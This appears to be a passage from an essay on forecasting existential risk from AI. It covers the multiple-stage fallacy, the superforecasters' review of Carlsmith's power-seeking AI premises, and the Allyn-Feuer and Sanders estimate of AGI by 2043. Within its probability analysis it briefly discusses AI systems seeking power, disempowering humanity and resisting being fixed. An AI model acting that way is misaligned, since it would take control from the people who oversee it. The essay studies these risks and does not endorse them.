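Soares also thought Carlsmith had split up the wrong outcome, because survival needs many things to go right. In his example, humanity needed at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a competent research culture. Someone who gave these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% would put the chance of survival at 22.5%. In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022), Soares gave a much longer list, including a leading developer having enough time to make its system safe and its staff noticing warning signs. He put the chance of ruin above 90%.

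Eli Lifland made a related objection in his review of Carlsmith's report. He wanted people to ask how likely the world is to reach a position where nobody will deploy an AI system that takes power from humans. He thought Carlsmith's framing led readers to picture one system or a few, and to forget how many developers there might be. If ten developers each had an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one did so would be about 40%. That chance would be much closer to 5% if they all relied on the same safety method, which would work for all of them or for none.

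The choice of framing can reverse the answer even when every number stays the same:

| Probability given to each of six steps | Risk of catastrophe if catastrophe needs all six | Risk of catastrophe if survival needs all six |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 53% | 47% |
| 70% | 12% | 88% |
| 50% | 1.6% | 98.4% |

The steps in the two framings are different events, so a forecaster can't simply choose one list, but one person's probabilities for both lists have to be consistent. Someone who gives 70% to every step in both lists is assigning a 12% chance to catastrophe and a 12% chance to survival, which leaves 76% for outcomes that are neither, and there are no such outcomes. At least some of the 70% figures must be too low, or some of the steps must be unnecessary. Soares advised writing out both lists and reconciling them, which is a better safeguard than refusing to multiply the probabilities.

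It also helps to ask whether each step is necessary for the outcome. Carlsmith thought Soares's three conditions for survival failed this test, since people might survive with less than 20 years to prepare, or with a mediocre research community if the problem is easy. He thought nearly any story of catastrophe from power-seeking AI would involve most of his own premises.

By 2022 Soares accepted that some items on his longer list could make up for others, and that the chance of survival was higher than the product of their probabilities. He said his pessimism came largely from one judgement, that humanity is not competent enough and is unlikely to quickly become so. A reader can dispute that judgement without multiplying probabilities.

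In the fictional dialogue *generalization and the multiple stage fallacy*, an optimist turns Yudkowsky's charge of a multiple stage fallacy against the pessimists. Her opponent supposes that two dozen things change once AI systems become more powerful than people, and that developers will not handle all of them correctly the first time. If each had a 95% chance of going well and they were independent, the chance of success would be only 29%. She replies that someone could have argued in the same way that no machine would ever draw pictures people enjoy, because it would have to learn hands, birds and pleasing colours separately. That argument fails because those abilities are not independent. One reader suggested looking at how developers deal with smaller problems, since a team that keeps anticipating them gives some reason for hope, while one that fixes each only after it appears is unlikely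 to anticipate the next.

Accusing a forecaster of the multiple-stage fallacy settles little, as a more recent estimate shows. The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog multiplied the probabilities of five stages and got a 2.6% chance of extinction or permanent loss of control from misaligned AI, a level of risk he called insane. Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, accused him of the fallacy. Harms showed that multiplying probabilities can easily produce a high estimate of risk too, since a 99% chance of surviving advanced AI each year implies a 63% chance of dying within a century. Bentham's Bulldog had already answered the general charge by saying that he conditioned each stage on the earlier ones.

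His estimate was low mainly because he gave only a 30% chance that ordinary training would fail to make AI safe, and only a 30% chance that better methods would then fail too. Doubling both would raise his estimate to about 10%. Harms therefore had to show that these figures were wrong, and he spent much of his reply arguing about the training methods.

### When careful outsiders are not persuaded

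Readers commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's 2024 post about its study discussed why worried experts rely on long arguments. One reader thought their position forced them to, because nobody has ever built AGI, no highly deadly technology has been cheap and easy to copy, and no supply chain has been fully automated. A sceptic can simply point to this history, but someone who expects a break with it has to explain, step by step, how the break would happen.

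Another commenter, a superforecaster who had worked on the 2022 tournament, agreed that this was probably the explanation but did not accept it as a defence. The commenter argued that forecasters deserve no credit for defending a difficult position. Long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong, on this view, and one that fails to persuade intelligent people chosen for their good predictions is probably too weak to be an exception. The commenter also thought the worried side had more reason to be biased, since AI safety researchers would be among the most important people in history if they were right. The commenter was criticising the quality of the argument and did not insist that the sceptics' figure of about 1 in 1,000 was correct.

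Others objected that the study had picked these sceptics because they already gave low estimates. The commenter conceded this but replied that the 2022 tournament had not selected superforecasters for their doubts, and their estimates had not moved much either. A domain expert from the sceptical group thought its members' lack of movement was still some evidence, since many hours of debate could have exposed flaws in their early thinking and raised their estimates by a few points.

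The strength of this evidence depends on how often such people would stay unmoved by a good argument. Suppose a reader gives an argument a 50% chance of being good rather than weak. If people chosen for their doubts would stay unmoved by 90% of weak arguments and 70% of good ones, their reaction lowers that chance to 44%. If people chosen without regard to their views would stay unmoved by 90% of weak arguments but only 30% of good ones, their reaction lowers the chance to 25%. These rates are invented, but they show why the tournament is better evidence than the later study. The commenter allowed an exception for arguments that depend on technical knowledge the forecasters lack, which may include arguments about whether training can make an AI system safe.

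The point about precedent explains why worried people argue in steps, but it does not make any of the steps true. The sceptics cannot rely entirely on precedent either, because they also expected a break with it. They gave a median probability of 90% that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. No such machines have existed, so there is no precedent for people either keeping or losing control of them. A forecast that people will keep control therefore also has to be argued in steps, perhaps that governments will regulate in time and that safety research will succeed. The worried group put this point first in the summary of its position, and one reader noticed that the sceptics' summary of that position left it out.

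Some worry about AI does not depend on a long chain of argument. The superforecaster who distrusted complicated arguments was more moved by a simple one, that if people create agents more powerful than themselves, those agents could end up dominating them, much as empires dominated the people they colonised. The commenter thought the comparison quite weak, because people get to design the new agents. The strength of that objection depends on how much control designers have over what they build, not on the length of the argument.

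## Two estimates built by multiplying steps

Good Judgment's superforecasters reviewed Carlsmith's report and gave a probability for each of his six premises. Compared with Carlsmith, they thought it more likely that powerful AI would arrive and be hard to make safe, but much less likely that it would take control of the world from people.

### The superforecasters' answers

Open Philanthropy recommended a $231,000 contract with Good Judgment for the reviews. Twenty-one superforecasters, ten of them listed as AI experts, answered independently in September 2022. They then discussed the questions on a shared platform, where other superforecasters added forecasts. Everyone could update their forecasts one last time in May 2023.

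In *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Carlsmith compares the final medians with his own estimates. Each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true, and everything has to happen by 2070. His argument concerns "APS systems", which are highly capable, make plans and are strategically aware.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters, September 2022 | Superforecasters, May 2023 |
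|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems become possible and affordable | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| 3. Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 30% | 25% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
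| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
| All six multiplied | 5.1% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Overall estimate | 5% | 0.3% | 1% |

Halfway through the argument, the superforecasters had the higher estimate. Their final medians for the first three premises multiply to 42%, compared with 21% for Carlsmith's figures. After the fourth premise the estimates are fairly close, at 10% for the superforecasters and 14% for Carlsmith. The fifth premise lowers them to 0.5% and 5.4%.

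Most of the disagreement is therefore about what happens after AI systems have done a trillion dollars of damage while seeking power. Carlsmith put the chance that people would then permanently lose control at 40%, and the superforecasters put it at 5%. Participants in the 2022 tournament had argued that society responds to danger, and a disaster on that scale would be hard to ignore. Governments could shut systems down, and companies would have trouble selling more of them.

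But the same disaster would also show that developers had deployed systems they couldn't control and that any existing safeguards had failed. That might reasonably make a forecaster more pessimistic about the next failure. To give 5%, a forecaster has to think the alarm would do much more good than the earlier carelessness would do harm. Past industrial accidents offer some support for that, but an AI system might resist being fixed, unlike the machinery in those accidents.

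The sixth premise, which Carlsmith regards as largely ethical, makes the factual disagreement look larger than it is. Without this premise, his figures imply about ten times the superforecasters' chance that people lose power, and including it raises the ratio to about 25. In the first round, nine superforecasters gave the premise at least 95% and eight gave it 20% or less. A few people changing sides can move the median of such a divided group a long way, so the fall from 76.5% to 40% may not mean that most of the group changed its mind.

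### Why the medians need not multiply

The superforecasters' final medians multiply to 0.2%, but their median overall estimate was 1%. These figures can differ without anyone having made a mistake, because the median answers to different questions can come from different people.

Suppose three forecasters estimate the chance of a disaster that requires two steps. Iris gives the steps 10% and 90%, Jack gives them 90% and 10%, and Kim gives both 10%. Their overall estimates are 9%, 9% and 1%, so the median is 9%. But the median for each step is 10%, and those medians multiply to 1%. If Kim had given both steps 90%, the medians would have multiplied to 81%, and the median overall estimate would still have been 9%.

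In the real forecasts from September 2022, the product of the medians was about three times the median overall estimate. By May 2023, it was about a fifth of the overall median. Over those months the superforecasters had lowered their estimates for all three later premises, but their overall estimate had roughly tripled. The group had also changed, because others had joined. The final figures are all whole percentages, so the published 1% could have been rounded from a number a good deal smaller or larger.

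Another possible explanation for the final gap is that some superforecasters distrusted the multiplication. Their survey included a question about the multiple-stage fallacy that Carlsmith's earlier reviewers did not get. Forecasters had to say whether the result of multiplying differed significantly from the probability they would have given directly and, if so, in which direction.

For 17 of the 21 superforecasters, the product of their six first-round answers can be compared with a single overall figure. Thirteen gave an overall figure that was about the same as the product. They may have checked the product against their direct judgement and found that the two agreed, or they may simply have multiplied. If they only multiplied, their overall figures can't show whether the format lowered their estimates.

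Three of the other four gave a higher overall figure than their steps implied. One gave 5% where the steps multiply to 2.8%, another gave 15% where they multiply to 0.4%, and a third gave 5% where they multiply to less than 0.01%, a difference of about 700 times. The fourth gave 12%, lower than the product of 16%. Rounding can't explain the second and third gaps. Those two superforecasters may have been thinking of routes to catastrophe outside Carlsmith's six premises, or may have trusted their direct judgement more than their arithmetic. Either would support the complaint that a list of premises can hide some of the danger its author is worried about, though two people are hardly enough to establish it.

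### A low median with some high estimates

Calling 0.3% or 1% "the superforecasters' view" also hides how much they disagreed. In the first round, two of them put the chance of existential catastrophe below one in ten million. One of these two gave 100% to the second and third premises but 0.001% to the fourth, which concerns a trillion dollars of damage. Five of the 21 gave overall estimates at least as high as Carlsmith's 5%.

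Among the 18 who gave a single number, the median was about 0.3% and the mean was 2.6%. Someone who thought each of the 18 equally likely to have the right model should use the mean, because one answer of 15% affects the overall risk much more than whether another answer is 0.1% or one in fifty million. The median is safer if the high answers were careless. But the extremely low answers need just as much scrutiny, since anyone who answers one in fifty million is claiming to be almost certain how an unbuilt technology will behave for half a century.

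Being listed as an AI expert made no obvious difference to the overall figure. The median was about 0.15% among the ten experts and a little higher among the others. The experts disagreed more and gave both the lowest and the highest estimates.

The superforecasters answered four further questions as a group. They gave AGI a 12% chance of existing by the start of 2043, 40% by 2070 and 60% by 2100. They also gave a 6% chance that, if AGI exists by 2070, loss of control over it would cause extinction or drastically curtail humanity's future by 2200. Multiplying 40% by 6% gives 2.4%, more than twice their 1% for Carlsmith's scenario. The longer period probably explains some of the difference. Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament also gave considerably higher estimates of the danger when a question ran to 2200.

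Their 40% for AGI by 2070 looks odd beside their 80% for APS systems by the same date. Carlsmith notes that the two are technically compatible because the definitions differ, but he wonders whether the difference justifies so large a gap. A forecaster could hold both views if they thought an AI system might plan and act strategically, and be better than people at some important tasks, long before it could match them at nearly everything. Definitions matter even more in the second estimate, which puts the chance of AGI by 2043 at one-thirtieth of the superforecasters' 12%.

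### Ten steps to AGI by 2043

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, put the probability at 0.4%. They wrote the paper for an Open Philanthropy contest whose judges had given estimates between 10% and 45%. The paper forecasts the arrival of a technology, so its very low figure does not imply a very low probability of catastrophe. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders agreed with the judges that AGI could threaten humanity's existence and was worth worrying about now.

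Ted Sanders had a good forecasting record. He finished 15th of about 10,000 people who signed up for SciCast, a tournament on science and technology, although most did not stay active. He came first of about 1,000 in a contest to forecast the American economy in 2014, and he won about $4,200 in a 2022 tournament on existential risks. He had a doctorate in applied physics, had advised semiconductor companies, and worked at OpenAI when he wrote the paper. Ari Allyn-Feuer, who ran AI products at the drug company GSK, had no tournament results. He instead listed public predictions, including one from January 2020 that the new coronavirus had a significant chance of killing tens of millions of people. Because he chose which predictions to list, his record is much harder to judge than Sanders's.

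They took their definition of AGI from the contest: AI that could be trained quickly and affordably to do nearly all valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less. They took this to mean that such systems had to be in large-scale use by 2043, and called them "transformative AGI". An AI that outperformed every scientist but was very expensive to run would not qualify, and neither would a cheap one that couldn't do many physical jobs.

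| Step | Probability, given the earlier steps | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| People invent the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| They find a way for AGI to learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour for the equivalent of one person | 16% | 3.8% |
| People invent cheap, good robots and build them at scale | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and power expands massively | 46% | 1.1% |
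| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% | 0.7% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% | 0.7% |
| War does not derail progress | 70% | 0.5% |
| A pandemic does not | 90% | 0.4% |
| A severe depression does not | 95% | 0.4% |

Most of these probabilities are moderate, and the result is low because there are so many of them. The ten steps would have to average about 79% to reach even 10%, the judges' lowest estimate, and about 92% to reach 45%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledged that multiplying ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds". They thought their own case was sound because they had looked for other routes and had made each figure conditional on the earlier steps. For example, they expected chip factories to be built far faster in a world on the way to AGI, and would otherwise have given a substantially lower figure for chip production. They also thought AGI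 would make war more likely, because a country that saw a rival about to build it might attack.

The running cost lowers their estimate the most. They estimated that a human brain performs 10^20 to 10^21 calculations a second, and that the hardware of 2023 was about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than a brain. They expected hardware to improve by at most a factor of 100 within about 15 years. That would still leave a gap of 1,000, so AGI could be cheap enough only if it needed a thousandth of the brain's computation or less. They were very unsure how much it would need, and gave an 80% chance to the range from a ten-thousandth of the brain's computation to 10,000 times as much. If that range is treated as a bell curve over powers of ten, the chance of needing a thousandth or less is about 17%, very close to the 16% they gave this step.

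### Whether the steps can stand in for one another

The paper drew long, detailed objections on the Effective Altruism Forum, and Sanders answered many of them. One critic told him that the whole strategy "looks crazy to me" and thought the steps were not separate requirements, since better algorithms can make up for scarcer chips and a cleverer AI can make do with clumsier robots. The critic compared the method to adding up five uncertain quantities. The total has an even chance of being above average, but the chance that all five are above average is only 1 in 32, so requiring all five would lead someone to badly underestimate how often the total is high enough.

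Sanders replied that the paper did allow for a wide range of computing needs, including software much more efficient than the brain's. The critic accepted this for the running-cost step, but asked what the 60% and 40% before it were supposed to measure if that step already covered how good the software would be. Sanders thought that separate factors were easier to forecast than a few large ones that combined them. This is a fair reason to separate them, but the critic's question is still a serious problem for the estimate, because a forecaster who can't say exactly what event each probability refers to may count the same difficulty twice.

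The critic also tested the brain comparison on self-driving cars. Driving surely uses more than 1% of a human brain, the critic argued, which by the paper's estimate would be at least 10^18 calculations a second. The critic thought self-driving cars in 2023 ran on about 10^14, ten thousand times fewer. If the paper's method were right, they should hardly have worked. Sanders called this an excellent argument but was reluctant to change his estimate much, because the cars still learned far more slowly than teenagers and he wouldn't expect one to drive well in a new city. He said lowering the brain figure by a factor of 10 to 100 would add 10 to 20 percentage points to the 16%. Adding 20 points would slightly more than double the final answer, to 0.9%.

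They disagreed most about whether AI would speed up its own development. The critic thought that AI able to do research would rapidly remove the other obstacles, including those in robotics. Sanders expected a milder effect. He reasoned that if AI did half the work of OpenAI's roughly 400 employees, they could do the work of 800, which would help but wouldn't transform the field. He thought money and computing power were the real limits, since AI companies hadn't hired the millions of clever people already available. Another commenter objected that an AI worker that never slept and could be copied at will would be worth much more than one more employee. Sanders accepted that this would be a bigger change than hiring people, but he still expected shortages of other things to hold progress back.

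A forecaster who expects AI to speed up research enormously will think that success at the first step makes most of the others likely, while one who agrees with Sanders will see the steps as closer to independent. The dispute about the multiplication is therefore largely about how much AI will speed up research, which the rules of probability can't settle.

### Derailments and lucky breaks

Another commenter found a problem in the last five steps, which together give a 62% chance that something derails progress. The first five steps have only a 1% chance of all happening by 2043. If they do, they will probably be completed shortly before 2043, leaving few years for a war or a pandemic to derail progress afterwards. The commenter suspected that the paper sometimes treated the steps as a sequence in time and sometimes only as a logical sequence.

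Sanders clarified that the derailments were events that would stop AGI from arriving in a world otherwise on course for it, and that not every war would be enough to do so. The paper puts the chance of a severe depression over twenty years at 10%, for instance, and assumes that half of such depressions would delay AGI past the deadline, which gives the 5%.

That answers the complaint about timing but leads to another. Much of the danger from war came from a possible Chinese invasion of Taiwan, where most of the world's AI chips are made. But by that point in the list, the world is supposed to be expanding chip production massively, probably in part outside Taiwan. Sanders called this a great criticism and said the figure for war might be too high.

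The same commenter then pointed out that the paper left out events that could speed up AGI. If a depression can delay AGI, an economic boom can hasten it, and so might a race between governments or an expensive early AGI that made key scientific discoveries. The commenter gave each of these three a 5% chance of bringing about AGI by the date in a world that would otherwise miss it. The chance that at least one does so is about 14%, which raises the final estimate from 0.4% to about 14%.

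The 5% figures were only for illustration, and the commenter admitted that they might be generous. According to the paper, in most scenarios where AGI doesn't arrive by 2043, it arrives decades later, and a boom would not make up that much time. But even at 1% each, the estimate would be just over 3%. Sanders agreed that allowing for such events gives much higher numbers and called it "very reasonable to do so". Given that, "less than 1%" is hard to defend as an estimate that takes everything into account, although AGI by 2043 could still be unlikely.

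Another reader asked whether the chance that the model was wrong must be higher than 1%. Sanders answered that 0.4% already expressed his uncertainty, and asked which error the reader had in mind. A probability doesn't need its own margin of error, but it does need to include the chance that the list of steps is a bad guide, which multiplying the steps can't account for. If someone thinks there is a 10% chance that the list is badly misleading, and would put AGI by 2043 at 30% in that case, their estimate should be about 3.4% even if they otherwise accept all ten figures.

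### What a low estimate for AGI implies about danger

The definition sets a high bar, so the paper's result is less reassuring than its title suggests. A commenter noted that an AI able to kill or overpower everyone need not be cheaper than a human worker, and may not need robots either. Removing those two steps raises the product to about 4%, and also removing the expansion of chips and power raises it to 9%. Both figures keep the paper's other assumptions, including those that critics thought too pessimistic about progress.

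Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had recognized part of this. They distinguished disasters in which an AI does one extraordinary thing, such as designing a lethal virus, from disasters in which vast numbers of AI systems gradually take over ordinary work. Cost hardly matters in the first kind, since the AI needs to succeed only once. They took the contest's definition to be about the second kind and forecast only that. Their 0.4% therefore leaves out much of what worried researchers fear, and multiplying it by a probability of disaster would not give the total risk from AI before 2043.

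Sanders doubted high estimates of AI risk, but he thought even a small risk of extinction could be unacceptable. He was one of the two domain experts who joined nine superforecasters in the sceptical group described in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. In another discussion, someone suggested that a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction would be an acceptable risk to take for OpenAI's next major model, GPT-5. Sanders thought this was "wild", since it amounted to 800,000 expected deaths among people alive today.

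Sanders also expected AGI to become much more likely after 2043. The paper put the probability at 41% by 2100, and when a reader asked about 2053, he guessed 3%. If his forecast was right except that everything happened ten years sooner, the probability for 2043 would be 3%, about seven times his estimate.

### How much progress since 2023 can change

AI has advanced a long way since the paper appeared, and better software most directly affects the first three steps, on algorithms, learning speed and running costs. Setting the first two to 100% and leaving the other figures alone raises the estimate to only 1.7%. Setting running costs to 100% as well raises it to about 10%. By the paper's arithmetic, AGI would still probably miss the deadline even if software succeeded completely, because robots, factories, governments or wars could delay it.

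But if the algorithms came early, most of the other estimates should rise too. Sanders had explained that the estimate for learning speed was as low as 40% partly because time was short. If the algorithms came in 2038, there would be only about four years left to train AGI for nearly every human job, including ones that need slow practice in the real world. He struggled to imagine an AI becoming the best swimming teacher in the world by trial and error on thousands of children. If the algorithms came in the 2020s, there would be much more time for training, building factories and recovering from a war.

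The evidence for the first three steps is also easy to overstate. One critic said in 2023 that the algorithms probably existed already, and that GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, could write for much less than $25 an hour. But the steps concern nearly all human work, and a system that can write, code or prove theorems cheaply may still be unable to nurse a patient or rewire a house. High scores on reasoning tests are good evidence about the algorithms but weaker evidence about the other two steps.

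Sanders named some developments that would change his mind, most of them about self-driving cars. It would fit his expectations if, by 2030, driverless taxis were common across the United States but rare elsewhere, and few people owned a driverless car. If the cars still had trouble with crowded car parks and unusual situations by then, he would think AGI by 2043 less likely. If they spread rapidly to many countries and could quickly learn unfamiliar signs and rules, he would be surprised and think it considerably more likely.

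## Whether a good record on short questions carries over

Ted Sanders's contest results are one reason to take his forecast seriously, and people often give the same reason for trusting superforecasters about AI risk. On hundreds of questions, events happened about as often as the superforecasters said they would. Their median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 is 0.38%, while the AI experts' median is 3%. People who make this argument say the superforecasters' estimate deserves more weight because of their record.

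The argument also depends on the assumption, usually left unstated, that skill at questions about the next few months carries over to a single event that has never happened and may be decades away. Superforecasters earned their records on questions that usually had past cases to count and answers that came soon enough to learn from, but a question about AI extinction has neither.

Some of the skill probably carries over. Someone who has learned to distinguish a 3% chance from a 10% chance, and to change their mind when evidence arrives, should have an advantage over any time horizon. Jotto999 (2022), in *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*, compared two groups, one well calibrated on three-year questions about AI and one not. Both might do no better than chance on thirty-year questions, but anyone who does well on them is more likely to come from the calibrated group.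 That is a good reason to prefer the forecaster with a proven record when two people are otherwise equal. It doesn't show how large the advantage is, and an expert's knowledge of the subject might outweigh it.

Researchers don't yet know much about how large an advantage people who forecast well on short questions have on long ones, because scientists don't want to wait fifty years for a result. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* mentions one encouraging exception, a study of forecasts made 25 years ahead.

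### What survival would show

Waiting until 2100 would hardly help show which estimate was better. If humanity survives, people who put extinction at 0.4% will have given survival a 99.6% chance, and people who put it at 3% will have given it 97%, a ratio of about 1.03. Someone who started out thinking the two estimates equally likely to be right would end up 50.7% confident in the lower one. Astral Codex Ten argued that people in the 2022 tournament probably hadn't shaded their answers to look good later, because they all understood this. Extinction would favour the higher estimate by 7.5 to 1, but no one would be alive to use that evidence.

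Forecasters normally get past this problem by answering many questions, but they can observe AI development in only one world. Suppose they could observe a hundred separate worlds, each developing AI at the same risk. If the risk were 0.4%, there would be a 67% chance that all hundred survived. If it were 3%, the chance would be only 5%. A hundred survivals would therefore be strong evidence for the lower estimate, favouring it by about 14 to 1.

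*AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, published by AI as Normal Technology, concludes that governments should not rely on any of these numbers, high or low, because no validated method produced them. Its two writers don't oppose forecasting in general, and one of them advises the Forecasting Research Institute on its panel of AI experts. Their warning is useful to anyone who treats 0.38% as a measurement. But a government that ignores the numbers still has to decide how much to spend on the danger, which requires some view of how large the danger is.

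### How the 2022 forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* summarises the results, which include four tests of AI. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to the progress that occurred.

| Test | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
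| MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (reading comprehension on long passages) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both the experts and the superforecasters underestimated progress, and the superforecasters underestimated it more on every test. On each test, the experts gave the actual result two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the tests were independent, multiplying those ratios would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But all four results were driven by language models improving faster than people expected, so a forecaster who misjudged that would miss on every test. The evidence is therefore much weaker than 65 to 1, and perhaps not much stronger than one test would provide.

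The groups' forecasts had also looked more alike at the time. According to a passage from the tournament's report quoted by Astral Codex Ten, their forecasts for 2030 differed little or not at all on the first three tests. The groups may have had similar central estimates, while the experts gave a higher probability to unusually fast progress.

One of the superforecasters' predictions turned out too low within a year. Their median forecast for the cost of the largest AI training run by 2024 was $35 million, but a leak in 2023 put the cost of training GPT-4 at $63 million.

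The superforecasters expected less change than the experts did in both climate technology and AI, which made their forecasts more accurate than the experts' on climate technology but less accurate on AI. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, when the superforecasters had expected 320,000 and the experts 600,000.

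Across all 38 questions, the gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was only 0.18 standard deviations, which could be due to chance. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than educated members of the public. Yet individual participants failed to beat two crude rules: assuming that nothing would change and extending the current trend. Many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly, so there was little room for skilled forecasters to beat the rules.

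The institute also checked whether the more accurate participants held different views about long-run risk, and found that every correlation was close to zero. The experts who were best at predicting other people's opinions in 2022 had given much lower estimates of AI risk, but accuracy about events doesn't similarly support those estimates.

The lack of a correlation isn't strong evidence that skill is irrelevant. A crude rule does well on the 38 questions, so they may measure skill poorly, and a real link between skill and views on risk would then be hard to see. *What did forecasters get right and wrong* concludes only that short-run accuracy has so far provided limited evidence about whose long-term estimates are most credible.

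### Whether AI is a special case

One miss on a group of related questions could be bad luck, but *The AI Forecasting Agenda* argues that there have been too many misses on AI for luck to explain. It calls AI a forecasting anomaly because the best human and machine forecasters have underestimated its progress every year. In one of its examples, from the summer of 2026, they gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, by the end of that year.

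Machine forecasters are useful evidence here because they do well on ordinary questions but haven't lived through earlier disappointments with AI. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time in September 2026. If such systems also underestimate AI, the fault may be in the forecasting method rather than the forecasters' temperament.

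Astral Codex Ten reports two explanations from people who study forecasting. The first is that all the misses since 2022 amount to a single miss, because AI abilities tend to rise together, and that the forecasts should do better in future. The second is that starting from the outside view, though usually more accurate, works less well in AI than reasoning from a big idea, in this case that AI keeps improving as developers use more computing power. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part in the 2022 tournament and was more worried than most, described how the outside view could fail. Industries rarely switch quickly from overstating their progress to understating it, so a forecaster going by AI's past would have expected more exaggeration.

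Forecasters have not always missed in the same direction, however. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* looks back at a survey of predictions for 2025. The combined forecast was about right on test scores, too low on AI companies' revenue and too high on how much the public would care about AI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well in that survey as people who expected it later, who were very slightly ahead. Forecasters could agree about next year's scores and disagree by decades about when human-level AI would arrive because some of them doubted that the scores measure progress towards it.

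People known for taking advanced AI seriously have both underestimated and overestimated the pace of progress. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report, which *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes as the landmark forecast of its time, centred its AGI forecast on the 2050s. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors* judges that date no longer plausible, although most of the report's assumptions held up. *AI 2027*, by contrast, predicted faster progress than has occurred. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), by the scenario's own writers, puts actual progress at 70–90% of the predicted pace. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks the gap is wider and growing. He compared the scenario with data on how OpenAI's and Google's staff use AI in their own work, and found that the tasks AI could handle there were much shorter than the forecasts implied.

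### Capabilities and danger

The 2025 results remove a reason for preferring the superforecasters' low estimates, but they don't show that the experts' 3% is right. A forecaster can expect a machine to win a mathematics medal much later than it does and still be right that people will keep it under control.

Hanania, in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, separates the prediction that AI will improve very fast from the prediction that it will transform the world. He thinks people who made the first prediction have clearly been right, and that this makes the lack of economic upheaval more puzzling. AI takeover is a third prediction, and it depends on what AI systems try to do and how people respond, which math tests don't measure.

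A mistake about capabilities should still have some effect on an estimate of danger. Astral Codex Ten tried to work out roughly how much in 2023, after ChatGPT and GPT-4 had come out. Since the summer of 2022, Metaculus users had raised their estimate of an AI catastrophe from 6% to 15%. If the superforecasters had raised theirs by the same factor, it would have gone from 2.13% to about 5%. But the institute went back to a few of them in May 2023, and most didn't want to change their answers. This was defensible, because most participants had already expected AGI by 2100 and had disagreed mainly about whether it would be disastrous.

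A newer survey gives another way to estimate the effect. In May and June 2026, the institute asked its panel for the chance of an AI catastrophe, with the same threshold as in the 2022 tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's answers under two assumptions about progress up to 2030:

| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
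|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best humans | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Going from slow to rapid progress multiplies the risk this century by five. Suppose a superforecaster in 2022 had been sure of slow progress, put extinction at 0.38%, and then learned that progress would be rapid. Multiplying by five gives 1.9%, still below the AI experts' 3%. This is a rough guide, because the factor comes from other people's estimates for a less severe outcome, but it suggests that correcting even a large mistake about speed would not make the superforecasters pessimists.

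People with excellent records do not all give low estimates. After a forecasting contest in 2023, the blogger Scott Alexander singled out a few forecasters for particularly strong results, including Samotsvety, Metaculus and possibly Peter Wildeford. A reader pointed out that all three gave higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster, but admitted that the sample was tiny, drawn from overlapping communities and noticed by someone who shared the worry. The sample is too small to show that good forecasters lean towards high estimates, but anyone who appeals to track records has to explain why these three should count for less.

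### The 2026 panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel, which began in 2025, includes AI scientists, people from industry, economists and superforecasters. Its members answer new questions regularly, so it is possible to see when they change their minds. In the survey of April and May 2026, superforecasters expected AGI slightly sooner than the experts did (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026).

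The survey defined AGI as a commercial system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. Both groups gave a median probability of 80% that most panellists would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happens, the superforecasters' median date was 2047 and the experts' was 2050. A forecaster who held both of the superforecasters' median views would give AGI about a 40% chance by 2047. This is a large change from 2023, when the superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's report gave AGI a 40% chance by 2070, though the people and definitions differ.

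These are strictly forecasts of what the panel will come to believe. The updated *Introducing LEAP* acknowledges that the Forecasting Research Institute had already revised one of its reports after readers found an error in how it presented a question framed this way.

Superforecasters also changed their minds more than experts did. The panel rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale where credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Over nine months, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89, and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06. Superforecasters succeeded partly because they were willing to update their forecasts, and this is some evidence that they do the same with AI.

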